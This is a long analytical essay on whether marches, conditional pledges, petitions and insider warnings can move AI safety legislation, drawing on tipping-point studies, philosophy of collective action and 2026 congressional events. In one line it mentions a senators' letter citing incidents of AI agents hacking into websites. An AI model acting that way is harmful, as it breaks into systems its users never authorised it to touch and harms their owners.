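A group can also get stuck with everyone taking part or with no one taking part. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling applied the model to faculty seminars, pick-up volleyball, jaywalking and applause. If 20 people will each come to a seminar only when at least 10 others do, a full room and an empty one are both stable. The empty room can fill without anyone changing their mind about seminars, but several people have to turn up at once.

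### Why 25% and 3.5% don't apply to Congress

Campaigners often cite one of two numbers for the threshold. One is 25%, which comes from *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, a 2018 paper by Centola, Becker, Brackbill and Baronchelli. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and earned money if both typed the same name for it. Each group soon settled on one name.

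The researchers then added confederates who always typed a different name, and varied their share of the group between roughly 15% and 35%. Groups switched to the new name when confederates made up about 25% or more of the group, and kept the old one otherwise. At the boundary, a group that switched had only one more confederate than a group that didn't.

This is good evidence that tipping points exist, since the researchers controlled the size of the minority, but it is very weak evidence of where one would be in politics. The players had no reason to prefer one name to another and earned money only by matching their partner's choice. A senator has donors, a party and their own opinions, and isn't paid to agree with constituents. Centola and colleagues expected the tipping point to vary with the setting, for example with how much past experience people take into account.

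The confederates also acted on their opinion, pushing the same name in every round regardless of the consequences for them. If agreeing with a campaign were enough, the 64% of Americans who think AI is moving too fast would have passed a 25% threshold long ago. A campaign that needed a quarter of US adults to act as consistently as the confederates would need about 67 million people.

The 3.5% figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. They estimated how many people took part in each campaign at its peak and compared this with the campaign's outcome. Chenoweth later noticed that none of the campaigns had failed after at least 3.5% of the population took part. In 2020, Chenoweth reported two exceptions,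 in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and warned against treating the figure as a law. Most of the successful campaigns never reached 3.5%.

In the US, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people, or 40,000 times the turnout at PauseAI's biggest protest as of February 2026. But there is no particular reason to think an AI law needs that many protesters. Revolutions often succeed because soldiers, police and officials stop obeying orders, whereas a bill needs a majority in both chambers and a president willing to sign it. Lawmakers pass many bills without any marches, and they can ignore a very large march if they expect to win the next election anyway.

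Few campaigns have reached 3.5%, so the data can't show a sharp change at that point. The comparison is also observational. A movement that can bring out 3.5% of the population probably also has many sympathizers who stay home and a weak opponent, and both would help it win even if fewer people marched.

### What one more marcher adds

Without a reliable number, a potential marcher has to treat the threshold as uncertain. Suppose that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50,000 and 150,000 marchers, and that about 100,000 people are expected. One more marcher then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of tipping the result. This is the same as an equal share of the credit for a successful march of 100,000. (It is twice the average effect as defined earlier, because a march of that size has only an even chance of success.)

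If only 5,000 people are expected, the direct effect of one more is nil. The table gives other cases, assuming that the forecast of attendance has a standard deviation of 20%:

| Expected marchers | Chance that the march succeeds | Chance that one more marcher tips it |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 40,000 | 0.4% | 1 in 950,000 |
| 50,000 | 4% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 1 in 100,000 |
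| 200,000 | 98% | 1 in 950,000 |

An extra person adds about the same to the chance of success at a march of 40,000, which looks nearly certain to fail, as at a march of 200,000, which looks nearly certain to work. Dividing the chance of success by the number of marchers gives 1 in 10 million for the smaller march and 1 in 200,000 for the larger one, so this average understates an extra person's effect at the smaller march and overstates it at the larger.

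Kagan, whose butcher orders chickens in batches of 25, argues that people don't need to know where the trigger is. If many acts together make a difference, at least one of the steps along the way must make a difference too. The arithmetic behind this is hard to dispute. If f(n) is the result with n marchers, then

[f(1) − f(0)] + [f(2) − f(1)] + … + [f(N) − f(N−1)] = f(N) − f(0)

The effects of each additional marcher add up to the effect of the whole march, so someone equally likely to be any marcher in the sequence should expect to have the average effect.

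Budolfson objects that people usually do have some idea of how close they are to a threshold, as in the T-shirt example. An organizer who has booked ten buses knows that 100,000 people aren't coming. Budolfson also argues that slack in a supply chain can absorb small changes before they reach anyone who makes decisions. Reporters round crowd counts, but this doesn't undermine Kagan's argument. If they round to the nearest 10,000, an extra marcher has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of adding 10,000 to the reported figure, and so adds one on average. The argument would fail if reporters repeated a number that the organizers made up beforehand, because then no extra marcher could change the count.

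Julia Nefsky criticized Kagan on other grounds in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2012). She argues that there may be no exact point at which a small march becomes a big one, just as there is no exact number of grains that makes a heap. If so, it's a mistake to look for the one marcher who made the difference. Nefsky adds that even where an exact threshold exists, Kagan hasn't shown that the expected effect of an act is large enough to justify it.

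Vagueness seems less of a problem for marches than for some cases philosophers discuss, such as pains too slight to notice. A committee either holds a hearing or doesn't, even if it may be vague whether a march counts as big. If the chance of a hearing is zero with no marchers and 50% with 200,000, the changes in that chance as each marcher joins must add up to 50 percentage points. Nefsky's doubt about the size of the expected effect is a stronger objection, and together with Budolfson's it is decisive when everyone knows a march will fall far short of the threshold.

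In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky suggests another reason to take part: an act that makes no difference by itself can still help bring about a result, as long as the result might not happen because too few people act. This may explain why people who join a successful movement feel they contributed. Helping in this sense doesn't raise the expected reduction in AI risk, so it won't help someone choose between marching and spending the afternoon on something else.

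The zero in the table also depends on being certain that the threshold is above 50,000. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is lower, with every number up to 50,000 equally likely. An extra person at a march of 5,000 then has a 1 in a million chance of bringing the march up to the threshold, about a tenth of the chance at a march of 100,000.

Small marches can have a larger indirect effect if they lead to bigger ones. If the first march draws 5,000 people and each later march is one and a half times the size of the last because people who saw it join, the sixth march after the first has about 57,000. One extra person at the first march leads to about 11 extra people at that later one, with roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of changing the result. If each march is instead four-fifths the size of the last, the movement never gets near 50,000 and the extra person achieves nothing. Whether the movement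 is growing therefore matters more to an early marcher's effect than how many people turn up that day.

AI protests have not yet shown steady growth. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported that about two dozen people rallied outside the Dreamforce technology conference on September 17, 2026. Small turnouts also give opponents something to mock. Welborn (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, used a small protest that month as evidence that the alarm was artificial. If lawmakers draw the same conclusion, small protests could hurt their cause, and f(n) would fall below zero before rising, although most tiny protests probably go unnoticed.

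### Pledges that count only if others sign

A conditional pledge is a promise to act only if enough other people make the same promise. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its funding goal. For a march, the pledge removes the risk of being one of only 50 people who show up. Someone who would march only with 100,000 people can sign today, because the pledge doesn't commit them to anything until 99,999 others have signed.

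The best-known attempt for AI is a proposed march on Washington to demand an international treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It grew out of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book's *March to Stop Superintelligence* sets a target of 100,000 pledges. The organizers promise to schedule the march if they reach the target, normally with at least a month's notice, and to turn to other strategies if they don't.

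The march's sign-up page had 711 pledges in about February 2026, when its designer appealed for more in *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*, a LessWrong post. By the end of May it had 1,056, about 1% of the 100,000 target, and another 1,896 people had asked for updates without promising to march. At about 100 new pledges a month, reaching the target would take more than 80 years. If the total instead kept growing by the same percentage each month, it would take a little over three years. In August 2026, MIRI was still recruiting on the same terms.

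The pledge solves one coordination problem but creates a smaller version of it, because people look at the counter before they sign, and few will bother with a march that seems certain never to happen. The designer therefore wanted to pass 1,000 signatures quickly, guessing that this was the lowest number at which visitors would start to take the idea seriously. The count passed 1,000, but the snowballing the designer hoped for hadn't started by May.

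Signing may still be worth the 30 seconds it takes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the final count is between 50,000 and 150,000, with every number in that range equally likely. One pledge then has a 1 in 10 million chance of being the one that reaches the target. The signer has to pay for a trip to Washington only if the march goes ahead.

Commenters on the post disagreed about whether 100,000 was the right target. One proposed starting with 10,000 people in San Francisco, and pointed to Moscow in 2011, where a first rally of 50,000 to 100,000 people led to a larger one. The designer replied that even 50,000 was far more than 10,000, that a 10,000-person march would take about as much work as a 100,000-person march, and that famous supporters might not help a second time. Another commenter said they would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but probably not for one of 10,000. If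 many people feel that way, a lower target could discourage some potential marchers.

Another commenter cited Greta Thunberg, who began her school strike for the climate alone at age 15. She had a threshold of 0, and her strike set off a very large movement. The commenter admitted that the example was biased, though, since nobody would have heard of Thunberg if the strike had failed to spread.

The wording of the pledge may also affect whether the march reaches its threshold. The sign-up page states that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. One commenter broadly supported the march but put the chance of this below 50%, and others expected the wording to put off people who simply don't want companies to build superintelligence yet. The designer agreed that a march of 100,000 would need a broader message.

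Other organizers have gone ahead without waiting for a target. In July 2026, marchers walked from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's headquarters. They wanted the head of every major AI lab to promise to pause frontier development if every other major lab credibly did the same. Because this conditional pledge needs every major lab, one refusal is enough to block it. The demand also attracted at least one marcher, Sloan (2026), who praised its elegance in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* and would not have joined a march with a vaguer complaint about AI.

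Working through existing organizations is another way around the start-up problem, because a nurse whose coworkers are all going needs much less reassurance than a stranger looking at a counter on a website. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a nationwide protest on October 20, 2026, brought together groups including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and Women's March. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered its rally outside OpenAI's headquarters.

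Signing a statement is easier than marching, and far more people have done it. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. It had more than 15,000 signatures on October 22, but later totals conflict. The statement's page showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In December, a list of letters beside the institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016) gave the statement's total as 134,015, the same figure the institute had displayed in February. A live count is unlikely to stay the same for ten months, so 71,390 seems more reliable, though it too may be out of date.

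The statement's declared aim is to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Kuran's silent dissidents lacked this. A famous scientist who signs can reassure a nervous colleague in a way the 71,391st signer can't, so an ordinary signer mostly adds to the evidence that the public agrees. On either count, the statement has at least 67 times as many signatures as the march had pledges in May, which gives some idea of how many supporters drop out when they are asked to travel to a march instead of signing a statement.

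### Which messages get people to join

A campaign can try to lower the thresholds by choosing a better message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, reports a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans the month before. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which includes human extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

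Jobs scored highest on average and children second. The three messages about children scored more consistently than those on any other theme. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth of six. Mental health scored low largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored about average.

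The test measured which messages people preferred, and nobody in it had to sign or attend anything. Because people were forced to choose, the results rank the messages without showing how much they differ in practice. A message could rank last of four and still be good. The focus groups give a more specific reason for caution about jobs. People cared a great deal about losing work to AI, but they rarely connected it with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so their worry may lead them to take a course rather than join a campaign.

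Averages can also mislead for the reason Granovetter gave. A movement needs some people with very low thresholds, and the message that moves them may not persuade most people. The thousand or so people who pledged to march on Washington did so under a slogan about everyone dying. According to the paper, people already working on AI safety respond unusually well to such warnings. Warning of extinction could therefore help recruit the first thousand marchers but work poorly on the next 99,000.

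Public attention to the risk of human extinction rose after an Anthropic researcher warned of it when resigning in September 2026, and some campaigns have since featured it prominently. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by online creators with a combined 300 million subscribers, opens with loss of control and warns that AI could be the last thing that ever happens to humanity. Irreplaceable used a quotation about AI killing everyone to promote its October walkout. These choices show that campaigners think the message will work, but they aren't evidence that it does.

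Polls on support for safety measures don't settle the question either. In February 2026, before the resignation, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters and found that more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. The survey asked people to choose between opposing statements, so it shows which side they favor but not what would get them to join a march.

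*From Catastrophic to Concrete* does give some reason to expect a change. It attributes extinction's poor score partly to how abstract the danger seems, and argues that people respond more to examples they can easily call to mind. A researcher who gives up a job over the danger is such an example. Extinction would therefore probably score somewhat better now than in October 2025, but losing a job is still much easier to picture, and there is no good evidence yet that the order of the themes has changed.

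## The view that insiders and elites decide

People who think citizens matter only through elites would expect a company insider to have more influence than a marcher, because the insider has knowledge and credibility that marchers lack. In September 2026, one researcher's resignation from Anthropic led dozens of members of Congress to call for action within three days, while a march on Washington might need 100,000 people to have any effect.

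In its strongest version, the view is also about where opinions come from. If citizens learn what to think about AI from politicians, experts and journalists, then a lawmaker who follows the polls is mostly following other elites. (Gilens and Page's well-known argument that US policy follows the wishes of the rich is a different claim.)

### Where voters get their opinions

The political scientist John Zaller set out this account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In Zaller's model, most people have no settled opinion on most issues, and they answer pollsters using whichever half-remembered arguments come to mind. They got those arguments mainly from politicians, officials, journalists and experts.

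A message has to reach people before it can persuade them. Those who follow politics closely hear more messages, but they are better at spotting and rejecting ones that clash with their values. Those who ignore politics would accept almost anything but hear very little. Suppose the least attentive people have a 10% chance of hearing a message and a 90% chance of accepting it if they do. For people in the middle the chances are 50% and 60%, and for the most attentive they are 90% and 10%. The message then persuades 9% of the least attentive, 30% of the middle group and 9% of the most attentive.

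Public opinion also depends on whether elites agree. Zaller found that early in the Vietnam War, when leaders of both parties backed it, support was higher among more attentive people, whether they were liberal or conservative. Once leaders split, the views of attentive liberals and conservatives on the war diverged.

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used data from researchers who surveyed the same people several times, because a single poll can't show whether voters chose a candidate who shared their views or adopted the views of a candidate they already supported. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush wanted to let workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed this. When voters learned where the candidates stood, few switched candidates to match their own view of the plan, and more changed their view to match their candidate.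 But Lenz found that voters did seem to judge politicians' performance for themselves, especially on the economy.

If public opinion on AI works as it does on Social Security, someone who spends a year talking to neighbors about AI safety may see them all change their minds when their favorite politician dismisses the subject. Persuading the politician would also persuade many of the neighbors. Voters might respond to a disaster caused by AI more as they do to a recession, because they could blame the people in office without having any view on how to test a model.

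Barberá and colleagues found more influence running upwards. In *Who Leads? Who Follows?* (2019), they sorted tweets by members of Congress and the public in 2013 and 2014 into topics, and tested whether a rise in one group's attention to a topic predicted a later rise in the other's. Lawmakers were more likely to follow the public than to lead it, even after allowing for news coverage. They followed their own party's supporters more than the general public. (Tweets are cheap, though, and a lawmaker can tweet about an issue for years without voting on it.)

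These findings are compatible, because Lenz studied the positions people take and Barberá and colleagues studied the subjects they talk about. Supporters may be able to choose which subjects their leaders discuss, but not the positions those leaders take. If so, Republican voters who worry about AI could get their representatives to discuss it, but would have much less say over whether the response is a federal law or a promise from the industry to regulate itself.

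American opinion on AI doesn't fit Zaller's theory very neatly. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Republicans are roughly 30% of adults, so even if the other 9% were all Republicans, about 70% of Republicans would want guardrails. Most of them had evidently not adopted President Trump's opposition to new restrictions. Zaller could reply that they had heard scientists, company bosses and other Republicans say the opposite. That may be right, but when elites disagree this much, almost any opinion can be traced to one of them, which makes the theory hard to test.

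### Why AI may suit this account

There are so few frontier developers that a handful of executives can delay a release or change a safety test without asking anyone. Judging a test's quality takes technical knowledge that most voters and lawmakers don't have. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that a senior Democrat on one committee wanted a special committee on AI because it would be "a waste" for the lawmaker's own staff to study the subject at length.

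Secrecy further limits the public's influence, because only insiders such as employees can object to a dangerous model that the public has never heard of. AI companies also make decisions faster than the political system does. As of September 11, 2026, the House had four working days left before a six-week recess.

Companies also have far more contact with the officials who write policy. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author used official disclosures to count UK ministers' meetings about AI from October 2024 to December 2025. They found at least 530 with the AI industry and its allies, and about one with the campaign group ControlAI. The science and technology department, which leads on AI, accounted for 314 of the industry meetings, or about five a week. Google and its AI lab DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 in total.

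The authors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and that they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They also say that the two meeting counts are not directly comparable. ControlAI concentrated on briefing backbench members of Parliament, whose meetings don't appear in the records. The 530 meetings were also spread over more than 50 organizations, so the average was at most about ten each. Many were presumably about investment or public services rather than catastrophic risk. Ten to one is still a big gap, but much smaller than 530 to one, and neither ratio shows that ministers did what the companies wanted.

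### What happened after Jacob Coxon resigned

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) linked the letter to a security incident at OpenAI. Its headline overstated the request, since the signers wanted the option to slow down later and were not yet asking anyone to do so.

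Jacob Coxon's post on X came six weeks later, on September 8. Coxon had quit Anthropic after four months, giving up equity in the company, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees agreed in public, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at over 10%. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported more than 100 million views within days, though from fewer people, since one person can view a post several times. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported a fall in AI-related stocks. By Sunday Coxon was on national television, in an interview that ABC News covered in *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over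 AI development pace* (2026).

Congress reacted almost at once. On Wednesday, Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. By Friday, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had demanded urgent action. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was circulating a letter that day urging Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session until Congress made progress on AI safeguards (Solender, 2026, *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings*).

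Lawmakers promoted at least six proposals over the following week:

| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do | Older than Coxon's post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require a way for humans to shut AI systems down | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; preempt state laws on AI development for three years | Yes |
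| Federal testing program | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control | Yes |
| Senate draft | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) | Give developers a duty of care; let the government block unsafe models; override state AI laws | Partly |
| Pause and ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | No |
| Second kill switch bill | Kennedy (R) | Require a kill switch | No |

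The Senate draft looked the most likely to pass because the majority leader, John Thune, was working on it. Two days after the post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they disagreed about how far it should go. The version described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would have given safety advocates a strong federal power but removed the state laws many of them wanted to keep.

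Johnson and Trump opposed any action. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Johnson said that AI companies could "self-police", and Trump called the alarm a "hoax". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's, Sanders's or Hawley's proposals. By September 16, the calendar left almost no chance of a law before the midterm elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

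The News International described Ted Cruz as a co-sponsor of the Senate bill, but Roll Call reported three days later that the negotiators had not released a text. There was still no deal by the end of the month. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The main AI bills are still in committee, and according to Newsweek, lawmakers are preparing to take up the issue in the new Congress, which convenes in January 2027.

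The episode supports the elite account in two ways. An insider got Congress's attention, and then a few leaders who control what comes up for a vote kept that attention from producing a law. But Coxon took the warning to the public rather than lobbying the Speaker in private, and without its huge audience, so many lawmakers probably wouldn't have responded within the week.

### Whether Coxon caused the shift

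Three of the six proposals were older than the post, and the Senate draft built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. Coxon can't have inspired those. The post gave their sponsors a reason to ask for a vote, as Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal did the following week. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that their letter to congressional leaders also cited recent incidents of AI agents hacking into websites.

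Advocacy groups were ready too. On September 16, eight days after the post, a coalition wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory safety standards, independent audits and no weakening of strong state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter, whose signers were as varied as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. Such groups can agree on detailed demands in a week only if they already have staff, contacts and positions on AI. ControlAI had also been briefing congressional offices for months.

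Earlier warnings from insiders are further evidence that the timing mattered. The News International points out that Geoffrey Hinton and Jan Leike had been raising the alarm since 2023 and that Congress did nothing. Hinton has a Nobel Prize, and Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, so standing can't explain why Coxon got the bigger response. The News International credits Hubinger's quick confirmation, which probably helped, but the summer's security incidents, the July letter, more capable AI and an election eight weeks away may have helped too. One episode isn't enough to separate their effects.

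Most plausibly, Coxon's post released pressure that had already built up. If both the pressure and the post were necessary, the activists and Coxon can each truthfully say that nothing would have happened without them.

It's less clear that ordinary citizens built the pressure. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that Anthropic's allies back several organizations that warn about AI. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, ran a premeditated campaign to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Both accounts are hostile, and a campaign's claims can be true even if it was planned. But if the accounts are right about who paid and organized, other elites did most of the years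 of groundwork. Some of the coalition's groups, such as Common Cause, have large memberships, so citizens played at least some part.

A later warning drew a narrower reaction. On November 24, Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models couldn't be released safely. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, quotes calls for action from Senators Mark Kelly, Brian Schatz, Chris Van Hollen and Bernie Sanders. The first three are Democrats and Sanders votes with them, whereas a handful of Republicans had joined the calls in September.

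The November report had more insiders behind it than the first warning but doesn't appear to have had a larger effect, which suggests that the number of insiders isn't all that matters. Its sources were anonymous, so the public had nobody to watch on television, and many of the lawmakers who wanted a law had already said so. Mills also wasn't trying to count every reaction. The demands did become more specific. Kelly asked for independent examiners inside AI companies, and Schatz attacked the idea of waiting until next year. The second warning may have done more to make existing supporters impatient than to win new ones.

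### What this leaves for citizens

Even if elites make all the decisions, citizens can change what elites gain or lose from those decisions. A Republican who backs an AI safety bill may annoy the president and attract attacks from industry-funded super PACs. Constituents can offset some of this damage with thanks, donations and votes. Lenz's findings suggest many lawmakers have more freedom than they think, because supporters who like them will often adopt their position. Voters may therefore only need to show lawmakers that backing the bill is politically safe, not that opposing it would end their careers.

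Citizens can also press for laws that protect whistleblowers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026, after OpenAI fired several safety researchers, twenty House Democrats asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers. Twenty members can't pass a law, so they could only ask. Existing protections may not help much either. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a group of current and former AI company employees complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

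The earlier example assumed a safety law that cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A rough calculation shows what a better whistleblower law would have to achieve to do as much good. Suppose each of the 1,134 people who signed the July letter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going public with a serious warning in any given year, which makes about one warning a year. If legal protection doubled that chance, there would be about five or six extra warnings over five years, and each would have to cut the chance of a catastrophe by nearly 0.02 percentage points. That may be too much to expect, since Coxon's warning has not yet produced a law, but a whistleblower law might be easier to pass than the safety law.

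Spreading insiders' claims takes less effort but more judgment. Coxon's sacrifice of equity is good evidence of sincerity. Suppose a researcher is equally likely to believe or disbelieve what they are saying, and that 5% of believers would give up their equity to say it, compared with 0.5% of disbelievers. Someone who gives it up is then about 91% likely to be sincere. They could still be wrong about AI, and the senior Democrat who wanted a special committee thought Coxon was. The same lawmaker said that people with extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. A citizen who shares every alarming rumor makes this problem worse, so it is better to share claims that come from named people with direct knowledge and that colleagues have confirmed.

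One more share of a famous post achieves very little. If 100 million views raised the chance of an AI safety law by 1 percentage point, someone who added 200 views raised it by about 1 in 50 million. That is a hundredth of the value of one letter in the example of 1,000 constituents writing to a lawmaker, though sharing a post may also take a hundredth of the time. Sharing a credible warning matters more when few people have seen it, because each new reader may pass it on. Most such warnings never spread, and the employees who posted them have risked their careers to reach a few hundred people.

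## Does public opinion change policy?

A warning from an insider may convince millions of people that AI is dangerous, but this makes them safer only if lawmakers or companies respond to public opinion. The three pathways predict different responses. If influence is additive, every rise in support makes a law slightly more likely. If a law passes only once support crosses a threshold, that threshold is evidently above 50%, since most Americans have wanted AI regulated for years and there is still no federal safety law. If elites decide, laws match public opinion mostly when party leaders and organized interests want what the public wants.

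### Why a match doesn't show a cause

Public opinion and law could match closely even if no lawmaker ever looked at a poll, because voters and lawmakers both listen to commentators and experts. Suppose 70% of voters want AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, and Congress passes a law requiring it. Lawmakers may have been following the voters, or a respected scientist may have persuaded the voters on television and the senators in private. In the second case, the senators might have passed the law whatever the voters thought. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey found in *What Moves Public Opinion?* that the content of television news explained much of the change in Americans' policy preferences between surveys, and that commentators and experts had very strong effects.

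Policy can also change public opinion, as when people get used to a law and come to support it. And some matches between policy and opinion are luck. A legislature that settled every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin would agree with the majority about half the time.

Checking that public opinion changed before the law did rules out some other explanations for the link between them. But a scientist could still have caused both changes by persuading voters quickly and senators slowly. A better test is to tell randomly chosen legislators what their constituents think and see whether they vote differently from the others. A few field experiments have done this, but most of the research compares large numbers of polls with later laws.

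### What decades of polls show

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared US polls and policies from 1935 to 1979 and found 357 cases in which opinion on an issue had clearly shifted. Policy then moved in the same direction in 43% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22%, and did not change in most of the rest. So when policy changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. The match was closest when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but warned against assuming that this was true of American government in general.

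AI regulation doesn't fit this pattern very well, because most Americans have wanted it since pollsters began asking about chatbots. Page and Shapiro's result suggests that a 20-point jump in support can move Congress, but it is weaker evidence that steady 80% support can do the same.

In 2003, the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies of public opinion and policy. Researchers had found that opinion had some effect in about three-quarters of the relationships they tested and a substantial effect in at least a third. The effect remained when they accounted for the activities of interest groups and elites.

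However, pollsters ask about issues that are already in the news, which are the ones politicians are most likely to worry about. *Democracy's Denominator* started with hundreds of issues on the national agenda between 1947 and 2000, then looked for polls on them. Across this wider range, opinion had little or no relationship with what the government did. Burstein's figures are therefore probably too high for a typical issue, though they may be more accurate for AI, which pollsters now ask about often.

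More recently, Congress's decisions on 103 major bills from 2006 to 2022 matched majority opinion 55% of the time, only a little more often than a coin toss would. The Senate was the main obstacle. Of the 69 bills that most Americans supported and that needed approval from both chambers, the House passed 60 and the Senate passed 37.

### Whether only the rich count

The most famous study in this field, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), is much more pessimistic. It used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes. For each proposed change, Gilens and Page estimated support among Americans at the median income and at the 90th percentile, recorded which side the main interest groups took, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

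Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income Americans predicted policy well when considered alone. But when they added the views of the rich and of interest groups to the statistical model, the estimated effect of middle-income opinion fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the rich and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and many newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy.

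Middle-income and rich citizens nearly always want the same things, so it is hard to tell which group the government is following. The correlation between their views was 0.94, or 0.78 after a correction for survey error. Bashir (2015) tested the method on simulated data in which middle-income citizens had about half as much influence as the rich. In more than 20% of trials, the method wrongly estimated the middle-income group's influence at essentially zero.

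In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same 1,779 questions and found that majorities of the rich and the middle agreed on 89.6% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a gap small enough to be chance. But the rich did better at getting changes made. Government adopted 37% of the policies that the rich but not the middle wanted, and 26% of those that the middle but not the rich wanted.

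Adding the poor gives a fuller picture:

| Groups with a majority in favor | Number of policies | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 546 | 24% |
| Poor only | 70 | 19% |
| Middle and poor | 54 | 20% |
| Middle only | 24 | 38% |
| Rich only | 91 | 38% |
| All three | 881 | 40% |

Policies that the middle and poor wanted but the rich opposed were adopted no more often than policies nobody wanted, which looks bad for democracy. But that row of the table covers only 54 policies, and policies that only the middle wanted were adopted more often than policies nobody wanted.

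The last row is the relevant one for AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails, so most of the richest fifth must have wanted them, even if the remaining 9% were all rich. When rich and poor agree, it hardly matters which of them lawmakers listen to. Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* finds that even when the middle and the rich differ in how much they support policies, policy ends up about where it would if politicians ignored the rich, because the two groups usually like the same policies most.

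Even when ordinary citizens, the rich and interest groups all wanted a policy change, it happened within four years only 40% of the time, 16 percentage points more often than when all three opposed it. Gilens and Page's model, which included all three groups, explained less than 10% of the variation in outcomes.

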